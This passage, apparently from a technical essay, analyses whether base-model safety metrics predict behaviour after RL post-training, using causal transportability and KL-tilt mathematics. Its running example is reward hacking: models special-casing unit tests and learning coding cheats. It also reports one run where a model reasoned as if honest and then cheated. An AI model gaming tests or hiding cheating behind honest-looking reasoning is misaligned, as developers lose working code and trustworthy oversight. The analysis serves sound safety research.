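| Outcome after SFT | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Outcome after recipe A | 12 | 14 | 16 | Ranking and slope |
| Outcome after recipe B | 30 | 31 | 32 | Ranking |
| Outcome after recipe C | 6 | 4 | 2 | Average level |

A developer needs only the ranking to choose the best of the three. Deciding whether the best one is worth an extra million dollars requires the slope, since under recipe B the extra money improves the result by only one point. Deciding whether the product meets a limit, such as special-casing in no more than 5 percent of tasks, requires the level, and a developer who relied on the SFT results for this would be badly wrong under both A and B. When the slope is as shallow as in B, even the ranking may be of little use, because repeated runs of one recipe can easily differ by more than a point.

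Medical prediction has documented cases of partial carry-over. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that trained risk models on several healthcare databases, combined them, and tested the result on a held-out database. Combining the models made them better at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients in the unseen database, but the predicted risks were poorly calibrated in both slope and overall level. This evidence concerns patients rather than language models, but it does show that a good rank correlation in a new setting is no reason to believe the predicted percentages.

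Whether a causal effect is "the same" under SFT and RLVR also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that filtering the pretraining data lowers the rate of special-casing after SFT from 10 to 5 percent, and that the rate after RLVR is 40 percent without filtering. If filtering has the same effect under RLVR, the filtered rate will be 35 percent if the effect is a constant difference of 5 points, 20 percent if it is a constant halving, and 24 percent if it is a constant odds ratio (the odds being the rate of misbehavior divided by the rate of good behavior). All three predictions use the same SFT data, but they differ because the starting rates differ and the effect isn't zero.

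Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target population*, stress that anyone who assumes a constant effect assumes it on a particular scale, often without saying so. A developer who fits a logistic regression with terms for filtering and the recipe, but no interaction between them, assumes that filtering has the same odds ratio under every recipe. Data from several recipes can show on which scale the effect has been most stable so far. Expecting it to stay stable under an untried recipe requires an argument about the process that produces the outcome, and Huitfeldt and colleagues found few such arguments in the published literature. For RL with a KL penalty, the mathematics of training suggests an argument for stability on the log-odds scale.

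Carrying over a difference can also require less information than carrying over a level. In *Variable selection for transportability*, Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) construct a toy example in which a program to prevent cognitive decline is tested in Finland but intended for the United States. Blood pressure and a gene variant both affect the risk of decline and differ between the countries, but the program's benefit in percentage points depends only on blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure alone therefore gives the right risk difference for the United States, but the wrong risk ratio and average risk. Similarly, a developer might correctly predict how many points a pretraining change will take off the outcome without being able to predict the outcome itself. This relies on knowing that the omitted variable doesn't affect the difference, and Mehrotra and colleagues warn that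 such knowledge is hard to justify when nobody knows the true process.

### Recipes outside the data

Even when the independence condition holds, the source data must contain cases like the target ones, a requirement statisticians call overlap or positivity. For Steingrimsson and colleagues, this means that every combination of predictors found in the target population could also occur in the source. A study of SFT runs contains no heavy-RL cases, so if the amount of RL affects the outcome, there are no relevant cases to reweight. A developer can fit a curve to runs with 0, 50 and 100 RL steps and read off a value at 3,000, but that value comes from the assumed shape of the curve. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, models that extrapolated past the source data gave unbiased answers, but those models used the correct equation, and nobody has that equation for post-training.

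Comparing a few recipes that differ in many ways raises a problem similar to one in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026). The paper uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans on household revenue in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differ between countries, and the analysis needs nine country-level terms to describe the differences. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine terms remain undetermined. Recruiting more borrowers in each country would make the six results more precise but would not add a comparison.

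The experiments of Tice and colleagues and of OpenAI provide one comparison between two recipes that differ in at least seven ways. Testing each finished model on more prompts doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Suppose that adding both RL and reasoning before the answer shrinks the gap between two base models by 12 points, and that the two contributions add up. A developer who plans to use RL without reasoning needs to know RL's share. It could be 12 points, or 2, or even 20 if reasoning widened the gap by 8. If the developer assumes that neither contribution exceeds 10 points in either direction, RL's share must lie between 2 and 10. The width of that range measures the uncertainty that remains under this assumption, which others can dispute.

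Pooling studies from different recipes doesn't remove the problem. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complains that conventional meta-analysis amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The average correlation between a metric and an outcome across eight SFT studies and two RL studies mostly describes SFT. Pearl instead proposes taking from each study only the parts it shares with the target. For instance, an SFT study might contribute an estimate of how the metric relates to behavior when RL begins, while only the RL studies would contribute estimates of what happens after that.

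### Writing the claim down

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into four dimensions: populations (the units studied), treatments, outcomes and contexts. These dimensions are a convenient checklist for finding where a square belongs.

| Dimension | In the developer's problem | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The base models, and the prompts that the finished models will receive | The study used 7-billion-parameter models, and the candidates have 32 billion |
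| Treatments | For a causal claim, the change to the pretraining data | The study added 5 billion tokens of documents, and the team plans to add 0.3 billion |
| Outcomes | The behavior of the finished model | The study scored two-option answers, and the client cares about edits to real code |
| Contexts | The recipe | The study used SFT and DPO, and the product will use RLVR |

When every model in a study was trained with the same recipe, the recipe belongs under contexts because it doesn't vary within the study. It would be another measured variable in a study with many recipes. Boyarsky and colleagues make the same distinction between characteristics that vary within a site and those that differ only between sites.

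Two recipes may differ in dozens of recorded settings, most of which probably don't matter. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, adjusting for causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, even when those causes didn't differ between populations, while adjusting for variables that differed but didn't affect the outcome made the estimates noisier. A list of the differences between two recipes should therefore start with those that could change the behavior, such as the reward and the length of training, rather than those that are easiest to spot in the configuration files.

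Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies a related checklist to AI evaluation. He calls a result "projectible" if the evidence warrants extending it to a particular set of unobserved cases. He describes both the source and the target of the extension by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. On this view, a base model and the application built from it are different objects, and a shared product name is no evidence that they behave alike. The idea is broader than transportability and has no theorem about when an extension is valid. For causal claims, Reynolds defers to the causal conditions.

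His main point concerns chains of evidence. Suppose one study shows that the base metric predicts behavior after SFT, and another shows that behavior after SFT predicts behavior after RL. It is tempting to conclude that the metric predicts behavior after RL. Write $B$ for the metric, $D$ for the behavior after SFT and $Z$ for the behavior after RL. The prediction the developer wants is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B).$$

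The first study supplies the last factor. The second supplies $P(Z \mid D)$, but the formula needs $P(Z \mid D, B)$. The two are equal if the metric adds no information about behavior after RL once the developer knows the behavior after SFT. That could easily be false. For example, two models might both special-case 1 percent of tests after SFT, one because it barely learned the trick and the other because SFT suppressed a trick it had learned well. RL might then increase special-casing much faster in the second model. Combining the two studies' results would then fail, even if both were correct and used the same models and prompts.

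A checkable claim would be, for example, that among base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with similar pretraining data, those with a lower share of misaligned answers will special-case fewer tests in clients' code after 2,000 steps of RLVR with a unit-test reward and no KL penalty. "The metric predicts alignment" is too vague for any of these checks. The more specific claim is predictive and covers only the models' ranking. Because it includes the training recipe, a study of SFT alone clearly doesn't test it.

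### Who knows enough to draw the diagram?

One objection to using selection diagrams here is that they presuppose causal knowledge nobody has about the training of large neural networks. Bareinboim and Pearl acknowledge that their analysis assumes enough structural knowledge of both settings to draw the graphs, and suggest that causal discovery algorithms might help where that knowledge is missing. But inferring a graph from data would require many post-training runs, and the developer has only a handful.

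The objection is easy to answer for the arrows among the five variables, which aren't in much doubt because the developer builds the pipeline and knows that pretraining comes before post-training. But the developer doesn't know which mechanisms stay the same when the recipe changes. A cautious analyst will put a square on the outcome for almost any change of recipe, and the diagram will then always lead to the conclusion that the developer needs to collect data under the new recipe.

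Huitfeldt and colleagues make a version of this complaint in medicine. Methods based on selection diagrams require researchers to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, which they think is rarely realistic. In their example, a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ between two countries, the diagram doesn't justify predicting the result in the second country, although most people would predict that homeopathy does nothing there either. Assuming a constant effect on some scale would justify that prediction. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their results are a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might modify the effect of any other, and that more findings would carry over under added assumptions such as additive effects.

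The objection is right that the framework can't show that a metric carries over to RL, but it is more useful for identifying what someone who claims this has assumed. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and papers on post-training often do the same by closing with a caution that results may not generalize to other recipes. A missing square is more specific. A developer who changes the reward to unit tests and leaves the square off the outcome is assuming that rewarding a model for passing tests has no effect on how often it cheats on them, which is hard to defend. If the developer changes only the order of the prompts, the assumption is that order doesn't matter, which may well be true and takes only a few extra runs to check.

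## Calculate how reward and the KL penalty reshape the base distribution

For RL with a KL penalty, a formula that explicitly includes the reward gives the distribution that would score best on the training objective. This lets a developer account for a new reward's effect on a finished model, which reweighting SFT results cannot predict. A developer who knows how often the starting model shows a behavior, and what rewards its responses earn, can calculate how often the optimal model would show it. Real runs differ from this optimum in several ways, but the formula still helps a developer see when a ranking of base models should stay the same after RL and when it can change.

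### The distribution that maximizes the objective

Take a single prompt. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward, and $\pi$ for the model in training. The reference is the base model only if RL starts directly from it. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Now define the exponential tilt of the reference,

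$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as $r(y) = \beta \ln\left(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\right) + \beta \ln Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the $\pi_0$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

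The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and argues that people should think of KL-penalized RL as matching a target distribution rather than as maximizing a reward.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect at all. (Several of the papers below write β for the inverse of the quantity used here. Their values appear here converted.)

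### How the odds of a behavior change

Let $B$ be a kind of response, such as code that special-cases the tests. Summing the tilt over all responses in $B$, and dividing by the sum over all other responses, makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(\text{not } B)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } B\right]}.$$

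Here $\mathbb{E}_0[\,\cdot \mid B]$ is an average over the reference model's responses that show the behavior. RL therefore multiplies the behavior's odds by a factor that depends on the rewards and on β. In the simplest case, every response in $B$ gets one reward and every other response gets another, and the reward gap $\Delta$ is the first minus the second. The factor is then $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so RL adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the behavior's log-odds.

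The table shows the endpoint for a reward gap of 1.

| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 94.3% | 99.96% |

The multiplier is about 2.7 in the first column, 148 in the second and 22,000 in the third. At β = 0.1, a behavior that occurs once in a thousand samples becomes almost universal.

At β = 0.1, the hundredfold difference between the top and bottom rows moves from the rate of the behavior to the rate of avoiding it. The rates of the behavior are now only four points apart, while the rates of avoiding it are 4.3 percent and 0.04 percent. The models' log-odds are exactly as far apart as they were at the start. This is the argument for expecting a constant odds ratio across recipes rather than a constant difference in points. If filtering the pretraining data halves the odds of special-casing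 before RL, it also halves them at the endpoint, provided it leaves the rewards of the responses unchanged.

### Rewards that vary within a behavior

Responses of one kind rarely all earn the same reward. The multiplier then depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which a few high-scoring responses can dominate. Suppose that 1 percent of the responses showing some behavior earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, for a mean of 0.01. A constant reward with the same effect would be 0.017 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. As β grows this equivalent reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the maximum. A developer who scores fifty such responses from the base model will more likely than not see only zeros, and at small β an average of zeros is almost no guide to the endpoint. (Whether RL would ever sample the successful responses is a separate matter.)

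With a pass-or-fail check, the multiplier has a ceiling. If a share $a$ of the responses in $B$ and a share $s$ of the others pass, it approaches $a/s$ as β shrinks. Dymetman calls the distribution in this limit the "filtered model", which is the reference model with failing responses removed and the relative probabilities of the passing ones unchanged. Suppose a model special-cases the tests in 1 percent of its attempts, that this always works, and that 20 percent of its honest attempts pass. In the limit, special-casing makes up 0.01/(0.01 + 0.198), or 4.8 percent, of responses. On a harder problem with the same starting rate and reward function, where one honest attempt in a thousand passes, it makes up 91 percent.

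The developer has to do this calculation prompt by prompt, because an average over prompts can be badly wrong. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time overall and special-casing again starts at 1 percent. If honest attempts pass half the time on every prompt, special-casing rises to 2 percent. If they always pass on half of the prompts and never on the other half, special-casing stays at 1 percent on the first half and rises to nearly 100 percent on the second, or about 50 percent overall.

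### Two base models that change places

Suppose the reward is the fraction of unit tests passed, and special-casing passes all of them. Model A special-cases in 5 percent of its attempts, and its honest code passes 80 percent of the tests each time, so its reward gap is 0.2. Model B special-cases in 0.5 percent of its attempts, but its honest code passes 20 percent of the tests each time, so its reward gap is 0.8. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, for model A and $e^8$, or about 3,000, for model B. Model A ends up special-casing in 28 percent of its attempts, and model B in 94 percent.

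Even a metric that measured both starting rates perfectly would have led to the wrong choice of model. The same choice would have been right with β above about 0.26, because the ranking reverses only below that value.

With constant rewards, the ranking holds if β times the difference in starting log-odds is larger than the opposing difference in reward gaps. A model whose odds of misbehaving are a tenth of another's has a 2.3 advantage in log-odds. An opposing difference in reward gaps of 0.23 cancels that advantage at β = 0.1, and a difference of 0.0023 cancels it at β = 0.001. If the gaps are equal, the order holds at every β, although the models' misbehavior rates may all be so close to 100 percent that repeated runs of one model differ more than the models do. If the gaps differ, then below some β the model with the larger gap ends up worse whatever the starting rates were, so a metric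 that records only starting rates can't rank the models.

Average rewards alone don't show which case applies. If the same two models faced an all-or-nothing check that honest attempts passed 80 percent of the time for model A and 20 percent for model B, the average gaps would still be 0.2 and 0.8. But some of model B's honest attempts would now earn the full reward, so the multipliers would be only 1.25 and 5, and the models would end at 6.2 and 2.5 percent, in their original order.

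### The KL cost of a rare behavior

A KL penalty protects less than one might expect against behaviors that are very rare in the reference model, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity. Suppose that a model switches entirely to a behavior with starting probability $p$ and keeps the relative probabilities of the responses within it. Each of those responses becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/p)$. That is 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) for a behavior that starts at one in a thousand, and 13.8 nats for one in a million.

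At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.55, both well below the reward of 1 for passing the tests. A small divergence per token doesn't rule out such a switch either, because a trained model that differs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token differs by 10 nats over a 1,000-token response.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show that a reward can look accurate on base-model samples and still favor bad outputs after tilting. In their simplified example, the model nearly always gives a good output and has a small total probability ε of giving one of many bad ones. The bad outputs are worth −1, but an automatic judge mistakenly scores them above the good one by a margin γ. The judge's average error on base-model samples is ε(1 + γ), which is only 0.002 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. With the same values, the bad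 outputs make up half of the tilted distribution at β = 0.145 and 95.7 percent of it at β = 0.1.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran experiments on clinical note writing and a sycophancy task. Reward hacking remained when they corrected the judge using expert labels on ordinary base-model samples, but decreased when the labeled samples were chosen to cover what optimization might favor. They were correcting a reward rather than a safety metric, but a metric averaged over ordinary base-model samples could also miss the outputs that optimization might favor.

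Limiting the KL divergence directly, instead of penalizing it, is an older idea. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy models to predict the scores of a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment, then optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with the tilt, that the effect of a flawed reward grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

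Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also consider the amount of preference data. In their account, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget in nats. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They applied the tilt by reweighting sampled responses, without training a model by RL. The square root of $\ln M$ fitted the peak gold score well, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest reward model, but $\ln M$ did almost as well at 0.988.

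The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This keeps the average reward from declining, but it doesn't prevent rare behaviors from becoming common. Even 600 comparisons would allow a budget of up to 6.4 nats, and raising a behavior's frequency from 0.1 to 50 percent takes only 2.8.

### What supervised fine-tuning aims for instead

SFT maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model. The ideal SFT model therefore copies the demonstrations' distribution. If 2 percent of the demonstrations special-case the tests, it does so 2 percent of the time, whatever the base model did. The tilt, by contrast, scales the base model's probabilities, so the base rate still affects the result.

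At their ideal endpoints, SFT would erase a difference between base models, while RL with equal reward gaps would preserve it in the odds. People usually expect the opposite. When differences do survive SFT, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it is probably because training stopped early or the demonstrations didn't cover the situations tested.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with RL in a model with just two behaviors, one old and one new. Training only on demonstrations of the new behavior drives the old one's share to zero, even if the model already represents both perfectly. If the training data includes a share of old examples, the old behavior keeps exactly that share. RL also preserves the old behavior when the target distribution includes it. But the paper assumes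 such a target, and when reward tilts the base distribution, the old behavior's share depends on its reward.

In their setup, the old behavior's probability approaches zero slowly. If old and new responses don't overlap, keeping 5 percent of the old behavior adds only 0.05 nats to the loss, and the gradient on its log-odds is proportional to its remaining share, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the last. A round of SFT could plausibly leave special-casing at 0.1 percent, which a test of a few hundred responses would probably miss. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the tilt raises that 0.1 percent to 95.7 percent.

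### Which recipes keep a KL penalty

Many recent recipes use a very small KL penalty or none. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001 and that DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, removes the penalty. Olmo 3 dropped it too. The table shows the multipliers that the published values imply.

| Recipe | β | Multiplier for a gap of 0.01 | Multiplier for a gap of 1 |
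|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* (2024) | 0.04 | 1.3 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| DAPO (2025) | none | no limit | no limit |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | none | no limit | no limit |

With a reward gap of 1, even the largest of these penalties would let a behavior that starts with a probability of one in a billion dominate at the optimum. At the DeepSeek-R1 value, a gap of 0.01 is enough to produce the results in the last column of the earlier table. These penalties all come from openly described recipes, and a developer using a closed recipe would have to ask for its value.

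Without the KL penalty, a pass-or-fail check has no unique optimum. Every distribution made up only of passing responses earns the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same response. As Dymetman points out, the objective scores them all equally, so what remains of the base model depends on the path of training and when it stops. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still defend the tilt as a model of such runs because training starts at the reference and rarely converges. That seems reasonable for a short run, but the developer must then estimate an effective β from data because it isn't set in any configuration file.

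### Where real runs depart from the formula

A recipe that states β may still not train under the KL penalty β implies. Computing the exact divergence over whole responses takes too much computation, so software estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate GRPO adds to its loss has a biased gradient, so GRPO doesn't optimize the intended objective. Another common estimate has an average gradient of zero when software adds it to the loss in the same way, so on average β = 1 pulls the model toward the reference no more than β = 0 does. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, a setup with an unbiased gradient trained stably and gave better results than the biased setups, some of which became unstable or collapsed.

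Two other common choices change the effective β. Dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, rescales the reward gap differently for each prompt. Resetting the reference to the current model between rounds multiplies the tilts from each round together, so ten rounds at β = 1, each run to its optimum, end at the same distribution as one round at β = 0.1.

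The path of training matters as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its push, so the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes pulls ahead. Take the model that special-cases in 1 percent of attempts and passes honestly in about 20 percent. Both kinds of success have the same advantage, but the push on the honest kind is some twenty times as strong. The tilt would preserve the ratio between them and leave special-casing at 4.8 percent, while this process would leave it lower.

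Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes it. But when outcomes are equally rewarded, the drift slows as failures disappear and the advantages shrink toward zero, so a run of ordinary length may end before collapse. By the same equation, a rare behavior with a large reward gap grows slowly at first, so a short run can end long before the behavior reaches its predicted rate.

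A network may also be unable to represent the tilt. Dymetman's toy example has sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a check that passes if the first and last tokens match. The policy sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it can't compare the first and last tokens directly. The filtered model spreads its probability over nine passing sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained policy instead put 97 percent on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. The other six passing sequences should have had about half of the probability but had almost none. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97 percent on 000 alone. If something similar happens in language models, the most common passing behavior after training may be the one that is easiest to represent, whatever its starting rate.

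The penalty does little to stop a model from dropping behaviors. If a model stops producing responses that made up a share $m$ of the reference distribution, and changes nothing else, the divergence is $\ln(1/(1-m))$. Suppose the reference model tells the user in 10 percent of its responses that a test can't be passed. Dropping this behavior entirely produces a divergence of 0.105 nats, which at β = 0.04 is a penalty of 0.004. Raising a behavior from 0.1 percent to 100 percent produces a penalty 66 times as large, and even that is small. The penalty therefore protects a safety metric that counts good behaviors even less than one that counts bad behaviors.

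Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and they disagree about its cause. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the target distribution itself. When rewards differ, a β such as 0.001 puts effectively all probability on one solution. When rewards are equal, solutions keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so lowering β never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that a large enough ratio of reward gap to β puts nearly all probability on one strategy despite a KL penalty. By the tilt formula, a strategy that starts at 1 percent reaches 99 percent once that ratio is 9.2. In Huang, Xu and Li's experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy fell suddenly late in training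 under five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty.

These explanations have different consequences for a safety metric. If collapse comes from unequal rewards, the reward gap determines which behavior dominates. If rewards are equal and training gets close to the tilted distribution, the starting ratio persists and the metric is most useful. If collapse comes from the training path or the network's limits, a modest starting advantage can grow into near certainty, or a behavior that is easy to represent can overtake a more common one. The experiments so far measure accuracy and variety, mostly on mathematics, and don't show which of these would apply to special-casing.

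### Experiments that vary the penalty

The clearest test of several values of β measures capability. In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference. With no penalty, the score fell immediately, although the training reward kept improving. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a value of 1 prevented it by keeping the model from learning much. As β increased, the divergence that training penalizes fell sharply, but the reverse divergence, which is large when a model drops behaviors the reference had, fell much more slowly.

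Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute varied β and measured reward hacking directly in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on programming problems that a model could pass by using any of three cheats. The prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. At β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. Further runs on the larger Olmo model also included β = 0.1, and the model learned to cheat faster at lower values of β.

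This agrees with the tilt but hardly tests it. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, with a reward gap of 1, even β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{50}$. The formula therefore predicts near-total cheating at all three main values of β, and the differences in speed have to come from the path of training. Testing the formula would require penalties large enough to keep the predicted rate of cheating well below 100 percent.

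The effect of β on wider misbehavior was less clear. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment on unrelated tests without a penalty. But the smaller Olmo model's average misalignment score was 4.0 percent at β = 0 and 4.3 percent at β = 0.02, and they ran few repeats. They also found that the penalty could change how a model cheats. In one pair of runs on that model, the cheating rates were similar, but with β = 0.02 the model more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. They don't claim a general effect from so few runs. If more runs confirm this, the penalty would make cheating harder to detect for a developer who relied on reading the model's reasoning.

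*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tracked the probability of bad outputs during RL under much heavier KL penalties. Weights of 0.1 and 1 gave nearly the same results as no penalty, so the main comparison used a weight of 10. With any penalty, the optimal policy still gives some probability to bad outputs that the reference model produces, and reducing that probability below its optimal level lowers the penalized reward. A KL penalty therefore preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad, to the extent that the reward does not counteract it.

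## Check which rare behaviors training can find and amplify

The tilt formula implies that even a one-in-a-billion behavior can come to dominate a model's responses if its reward is far enough above that of the alternatives. A real run may never get near that endpoint, because RL learns only from responses the model samples. A run can directly reinforce a rare behavior only if it samples the behavior at least once and that response scores above its group's average. A developer who knows roughly how often the starting model shows the behavior, and what reward it would receive, can estimate how likely both conditions are.

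### The chance of sampling a behavior

If a share $p$ of rollouts show a behavior, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent rollouts shows it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) applies this formula to a single group of rollouts, but it also holds for a training step or a whole run as long as $p$ stays the same. The table assumes 128 rollouts per step.

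| Starting rate | One step (128 rollouts) | 100 steps (12,800 rollouts) | 10 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 18.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.3% | nearly 100% |

A model that special-cases tests in 0.16 percent of its rollouts will do so about 20 times in 100 steps, even if training never raises the rate. A one-in-a-million behavior will probably not appear in those 100 steps, but a run with 10 million rollouts should sample it about ten times. Light and heavy RL can therefore turn the same base model into different assistants simply because only the heavy run samples some rare behaviors.

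Whether RL can find and amplify a behavior depends on how often the model shows it on the training prompts when RL begins. An ordinary test may measure that rate as zero even for a behavior that RL can amplify. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model hacked the reward in 0.0 percent of coding tasks before RL, under every system prompt tried. After RL, it did so in 49.8 percent of tasks under the prompt used in training.

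### Scoring above the group

GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so a special-cased solution gets the largest advantage when every other response in the group fails and no advantage when they all pass. RL therefore reinforces special-casing most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly, and a developer needs to know how often the model special-cases those problems before RL starts.

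The same starting model can cheat often or rarely after RL, depending on what the training rewards. Khursheed and colleagues tested two models on coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. Both rarely cheated before RL. After RL that rewarded cheating, they cheated 52 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 and 6.4 percent after ordinary coding RL.

A group can also produce an update without containing the rare behavior at all. In Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, the probability of this is

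$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N,$$

where $N$ is the group size, $\mu$ the share of all responses that pass, and $\tau$ the share that pass by means of the rare behavior. The first term is the chance that the group contains no case of the behavior. The other two remove the groups in which everything passes or everything fails, since those teach nothing.

For the model that special-cases in 1 percent of attempts and passes honestly in 19.8 percent, the probability that a group contains both honest passes and failures but no special-casing is 31 percent for groups of two, 77 percent for groups of eight, 53 percent for groups of 64 and 8 percent for groups of 256. An update on such a group makes honest solutions more likely and, because probabilities must sum to 1, can make special-casing less likely. Plyusov and colleagues regard this effect as a problem because it can make a model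 lose its unusual correct answers. The same effect is helpful when the unusual answer is a cheat.

Even when the run samples a rare success, training may not make it more likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct training samples before and after GRPO and found that the least likely ones almost never became more likely. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a solution with a probability far below one over the group size can't recover. But in their analysis, every correct solution gets the same reward. A rare behavior that gets a higher reward than the alternatives has a better chance of being amplified.

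### A secretly rewarded word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes the most direct test of how starting frequency affects amplification. The company asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest, and gave extra reward to any story that contained a chosen word, which the prompt never mentioned. It repeated the experiment with words that varied in how naturally they fit such a story. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

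| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before RL | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Every word became common, but the rarer ones took longer than their lower starting log-odds alone would explain. "Midnight" and "forgotten" both gained about 0.23 in log-odds per step on the way to 50 percent. At that pace, "copper" and "ocean" would have reached 50 percent in about 25 steps and "Tuesday" in fewer than 30. Most of the extra steps presumably came early, when few stories contained the word and the model had little to learn from.

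Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this only down to about one response in 600, a rate at which the run should sample the word every five or six steps. It did not test a word so rare that the run would probably never sample it. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six measured frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared just once in 640 stories.

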